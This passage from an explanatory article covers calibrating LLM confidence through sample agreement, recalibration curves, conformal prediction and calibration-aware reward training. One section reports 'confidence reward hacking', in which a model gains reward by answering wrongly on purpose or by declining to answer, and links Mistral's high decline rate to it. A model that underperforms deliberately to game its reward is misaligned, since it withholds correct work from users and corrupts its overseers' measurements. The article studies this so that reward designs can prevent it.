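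None of these methods can reliably catch an error that nearly all models make. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%.

*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) tested 37 models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that every model got wrong. On these questions, the share of models choosing the most popular wrong option ranged from about 23%, roughly what random choice would produce, to 100%. The answer key may be wrong for some of these questions. If the key is right and all 37 models choose the same wrong option, comparing their answers doesn't expose the error, and the user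 needs evidence from outside the models, such as the text of the relevant law for a legal question.

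## Can agreement be recalibrated, or trained, to match accuracy?

Suppose when 90% of a model's samples agree, their shared answer is right only 60% of the time. A user with an answer key can measure this gap and correct it by converting agreement rates into more realistic probabilities or by retraining the model so that its samples agree mainly when they are right.

### Fitting a curve to known answers

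The user first samples the model on questions with known answers. For each one, they record the agreement rate and whether the most common answer was right. Suppose 600 questions, with ten samples each, give these results:

| Agreement rate | Questions | Right | Isotonic confidence | Platt confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 100 | 35 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| 0.7 | 100 | 50 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| 0.8 | 100 | 46 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
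| 0.9 | 100 | 60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1.0 | 200 | 137 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

At an agreement rate of 0.9, 60 of the 100 answers were right, so both methods turn 0.9 into 0.60.

Isotonic regression finds the best-fitting step curve that never falls as agreement rises. In this example, accuracy drops from 50% at an agreement rate of 0.7 to 46% at 0.8, so the method pools the two groups and assigns both the combined accuracy of 48%.

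Platt scaling fits a smooth curve with two settings, *a* and *b*. If *r* is the agreement rate and *c* the corrected confidence, then

ln(*c*/(1 − *c*)) = *a* ln(*r*/(1 − *r*)) + *b*.

The best fit here has *a* ≈ 0.5 and *b* ≈ −0.69, which means halving the square root of the odds. An agreement rate of 0.9 has odds of 9 to 1, which become 1.5 to 1, or a probability of 0.60. A rate of 1 has infinite odds, so the calculation treats it as 0.95.

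Isotonic regression can fit any rising pattern, but it also fits noise. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) points out that the method has no minimum group size, which matters when data are scarce. Even with 100 questions, 60 right answers give a 95% Wilson interval of 50% to 69% for accuracy.

In *Uncertainty Distillation*, Hager, Mueller and colleagues (2025) drew 100 samples for each of 20,000 labelled questions and fitted isotonic regression directly to the answer frequencies. They then trained the model to state the corrected confidence in words, from "very low" to "very high". On new questions from the same two datasets, two small models' most confident answers were right 76% to 83% of the time.

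### Why the curve can't pick out the wrong answers

Both curves give every unanimous answer in the example a confidence of 0.69. That is correct on average, but 63 of those 200 answers are wrong, and both curves lower confidence by the same amount for the wrong answers as for the right ones. A strictly rising curve keeps the scores in the same order, so it leaves AUROC unchanged. Isotonic regression can lose some discrimination by merging different scores, as it does here with 0.7 and 0.8.

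*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) shows this pattern across 36 combinations of model and dataset. Applying isotonic regression to token probabilities reduced the average calibration error from 0.197 to 0.069, but AUROC hardly changed, going from 0.655 to 0.647. The method needs no answer key because it fits the curve to whether a second response agrees with the first, so it treats an error that the model repeats as if it were correct.

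Separating right unanimous answers from wrong ones requires extra information, such as the topic. Suppose 90 of 100 unanimous answers about geography are right, and 47 of 100 about law. Fitting a separate curve for each topic would give the geography answers a confidence of 0.90 and the law answers 0.47. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) proposes fitting a Platt curve to each cluster of similar cases, though each curve then has fewer labelled examples.

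Agreement can also be adjusted using the confidence a model states in other answers. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, prompt a model to rate its confidence in its own answer and, separately, in several alternatives. If it rates its answer 0.9 and two incompatible alternatives 0.6 each, the total is 2.1, and dividing by that total lowers 0.9 to 0.43. They then average this figure with the agreement rate, so a unanimous answer would score 0.71. With 10 calls to the model, the method was better calibrated than the agreement rate from 100 samples.

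### Does a fitted curve work on other questions?

Zollo and colleagues also fitted curves on one kind of question and tested them on another. These are the average calibration errors for token probabilities:

| Change between fitting and testing | No correction | Isotonic curve |
|---|---|---|
| Different languages, same maths problems | 0.135 | 0.081 |
| Different factual datasets | 0.290 | 0.180 |
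| Different maths datasets | 0.101 | 0.140 |

The curve still helped in two of the three cases, but when it was fitted on one maths dataset and used on another, it was worse than no correction. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) reports the same reversal in image classifiers when the new images are very different from the old ones.

A recalibration curve fitted to agreement rates on one kind of question would probably also transfer poorly to another. In the same experiments, the raw agreement rate from 100 samples had a calibration error of 0.037 on maths and 0.144 on factual questions. If most of the error on factual questions is overconfidence, a curve fitted to those questions would make the confidence assigned to maths answers too low.

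### Sets of answers with a guarantee

Conformal prediction produces a set of answers that should contain the right one a chosen percentage of the time. It can use the frequencies of sampled answers as scores. With a target of 90% and 99 labelled questions for calibration, it works as follows:

1. Sample the model on each calibration question. The question's score is 1 minus the share of samples that gave the right answer.
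2. Take the 90th smallest of the 99 scores as the threshold. Suppose it is 0.8, so that the right answer made up at least 20% of the samples on 90 of the questions.
3. For a new question, keep every answer that makes up at least 20% of the samples.

The batch about Zeus split 7, 2 and 1, so its set would contain Olympia and Corinth but not Athens.

If the new question comes from the same source as the calibration questions, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set contains the right answer. The formal condition is exchangeability, which means the order of the questions carries no information. The guarantee holds even if the model is badly overconfident.

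The 90% target is an average over questions like those used for calibration. If four fifths of the questions are easy, sets that contain the right answer for 98% of easy questions and 58% of hard ones meet the target. When every sample gives the same wrong answer, the set cannot contain the right one, so the permitted 10% of misses can include many of the model's most confident mistakes.

Conformal methods based on samples also have to handle questions whose right answer is never sampled. *API Is Enough* (2024), an early method of this kind, gives such questions an infinite score. If this happens on 15 of the 99 calibration questions, the 90th smallest score is infinite, and even a set of all the sampled answers would contain the right one only about 85% of the time. *Beyond Surface Statistics* (Wang, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) keeps these questions in the calibration data, because dropping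 them would make the calibration questions easier than the ones the model will later be given.

### Coverage and set sizes in practice

Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen*, get around the limit by adding an "everything else" label for all the answers that did not appear in the samples. A set with this label always counts as containing the right answer, but it gives the user little information. The method decides when to include the label using the Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass, which is the total probability of the answers not yet sampled. It stops sampling when another draw would reduce that mass only slightly.

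They compared it with two earlier methods, CLM and SCOPE-Gen, using the same average number of samples. They had to add the "everything else" label to both, since neither was designed for it:

| Task and target | Coverage, new method | Sets with "everything else", new method | CLM | SCOPE-Gen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric shapes, 60% | 61% | 7% | 40% | 38% |
| Date problems, 70% | 71% | 25% | 32% | 51% |
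| GSM8K, 95% | 95% | 16% | 70% | 61% |

The label accounts for part of this coverage. On the date problems, a quarter of the sets automatically counted as correct, so the other sets contained the right answer only about 61% of the time.

Wang, Kuang and colleagues combine answer frequency with a measure of how much the question changes the predictions at each layer of the network. They tested five open-weight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. On MMLU-Pro, with 50 samples per question and a target of at most 10% misses, their sets missed the right answer 8.7% of the time. On TriviaQA, with ten samples and a 30% target, the results for Qwen2.5-7B were:

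| Score | Missed the right answer | Average answers per set |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 22.9% | 2.46 |
| SConU-Pro (an earlier method) | 21.5% | 2.30 |
| Frequency plus internal measure | 19.2% | 1.98 |

Wang, Kuang and colleagues also calibrated on one MMLU-Pro subject and tested on another, which breaks exchangeability and removes the guarantee. The new score missed 11.9% of right answers, with 1.80 answers per set, while SConU-Pro missed 14.4%, with 2.17 answers per set. Internal information seems to make the sets more robust, but they state that it does not restore the guarantee.

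### Training samples to agree only when they are right

Ordinary reward training can make a model's wrong answers more consistent, because it gives every wrong answer the same reward whether or not the other samples repeat it. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, change the reward to discourage this. For each question the model writes eight responses, and each response earns two rewards:

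- The correctness reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.
- The calibration reward for a right answer is the share of the other seven responses that agree with it. For a wrong answer, it is the share that disagree.

The total is the correctness reward plus *λ* times the calibration reward. Both rewards apply from the start, but *λ* rises from 0.8 to 1.2 during training, so correctness counts for more at first and calibration for more at the end. Suppose three of the eight responses are right, four give 12 and one gives 15:

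| Answer | Correctness | Calibration | Total at *λ* = 0.8 | Total at *λ* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right (three responses) | 1 | 2/7 | 1.23 | 1.34 |
| 12 (four responses) | 0 | 4/7 | 0.46 | 0.69 |
| 15 (one response) | 0 | 1 | 0.80 | 1.20 |

Training compares the responses within each group, so it makes the right answer more likely and discourages the shared mistake most.

The low starting weight protects right answers that are still rare. If one response is right and the other seven give different wrong answers, the right one has a calibration reward of 0 and each wrong one has 1. At *λ* = 0.8 the right response still gets a higher total reward than each wrong one (1 versus 0.8), but at *λ* = 1.2 it would get a lower one. When Yu and colleagues used the calibration reward alone, Llama's accuracy on HotpotQA fell from 19% to about 3%. The exact schedule mattered much less, with a final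 calibration error on Qwen of 0.115 for the rising weight and 0.118 for a constant weight of 1.

If all eight responses make the same mistake, they all earn the same total, so comparing them within the group provides no training signal. A model that gives a wrong answer with probability 0.99 would produce such a group 92% of the time.

### Results on familiar and new questions

Yu and colleagues trained Llama, Qwen and Mistral models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 10,000 HotpotQA questions, then tested them on HotpotQA, TriviaQA, Natural Questions and MS MARCO, a collection of web searches. They calculated confidence as e raised to the power of minus the semantic entropy of 16 samples. A unanimous batch scores 1, and the batch about Zeus would score 0.45.

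They also tested two methods that train a model to state its confidence. RLCR rewards both correctness and accurate confidence, while Rewarding Doubt rewards only accurate confidence. These are averages over the three models:

| Training | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Calibration error, other sets | AUROC, HotpotQA | AUROC, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.285 | 0.186 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
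| Correctness only | 0.270 | 0.198 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Rewarding Doubt | 0.146 | 0.153 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| RLCR | 0.208 | 0.173 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Correctness and agreement | 0.103 | 0.121 | 0.90 | 0.81 |

Unlike fitting a curve, training on agreement also improved discrimination, because it changed the answers. On HotpotQA, the models averaged 27% accuracy after this training, compared with 29% after training on correctness alone and 22% before training.

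The gains were smaller on new datasets. Calibration error fell by 64% on HotpotQA but by about 35% on the others, and Mistral's error on MS MARCO was still 0.25. All four datasets contain short factual questions, so the results don't show whether the gains would extend to maths, code or long answers.

The comparison with stated confidence is also uneven. The stated-confidence methods were graded on a single answer, but for the sampling methods, the AUROC counted a question as right only if at least half of the samples were right. If the most common answer was correct but appeared in only seven of 16 samples, the question counted as wrong, which helps any score based on agreement. RLCR's training also included source passages that were missing from the test.

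### Rewards for stated confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), who introduced RLCR in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, reward a model with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared difference between its stated confidence and that result. Without the correctness term, a model could earn more by being wrong on purpose. Suppose its best answer has a 60% chance of being right:

| Reward | Best answer, confidence 0.6 | Deliberately wrong answer, confidence 0 |
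|---|---|---|
| Squared penalty only | −0.24 | 0 |
| Correctness minus squared penalty | 0.36 | 0 |
| Correctness plus logarithm of the probability given to the result | −0.07 | 0 |

The logarithmic reward fails because its penalty has no upper limit and can outweigh the reward for being right. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, call the resulting behaviour confidence reward hacking. They found it on some questions and derived the conditions a reward must meet to prevent it. Declining to answer can serve the same purpose as a wrong answer. Mistral declined 34.5% of HotpotQA questions after training with Rewarding Doubt, which uses a logarithmic reward without a correctness term, so hacking is a plausible explanation.

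Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA with passages available. In their own tests, calibration error was 0.03 with RLCR and 0.37 with the correctness reward alone, at nearly the same accuracy. On six other datasets, RLCR's error was seven times as large, at 0.21, but still well below the 0.46 with the correctness reward alone. *CALIBER* (2026), which trains models to state a confidence both before and after reasoning, also improved calibration on new datasets but left sizeable errors.

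### When the model is updated

Further training can change how accurate a model is at a given level of agreement. When Yu and colleagues trained Llama on correctness alone, its accuracy on Natural Questions stayed at 45%, but the calibration error of the same entropy-based score rose from 0.119 to 0.169. A recalibration curve fitted before that training would no longer fit. Recalibration settings may also not transfer from one study to another. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) applied a Platt multiplier of √3 from earlier work to new forecasts by language models, and the Brier score got slightly worse, from 0.152 to 0.154.

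A conformal threshold also goes out of date when the model changes, because its calibration scores come from the old model's samples. For both methods, the user can sample the new model on the same labelled questions and recalculate. This works only if the new model did not train on those questions, because training on them would make it more accurate on them than on others.

Calibration training is harder to renew because its effect is in the model's weights. Yu and colleagues tested their models right after training, and a later round of ordinary reward training could undo the gain.
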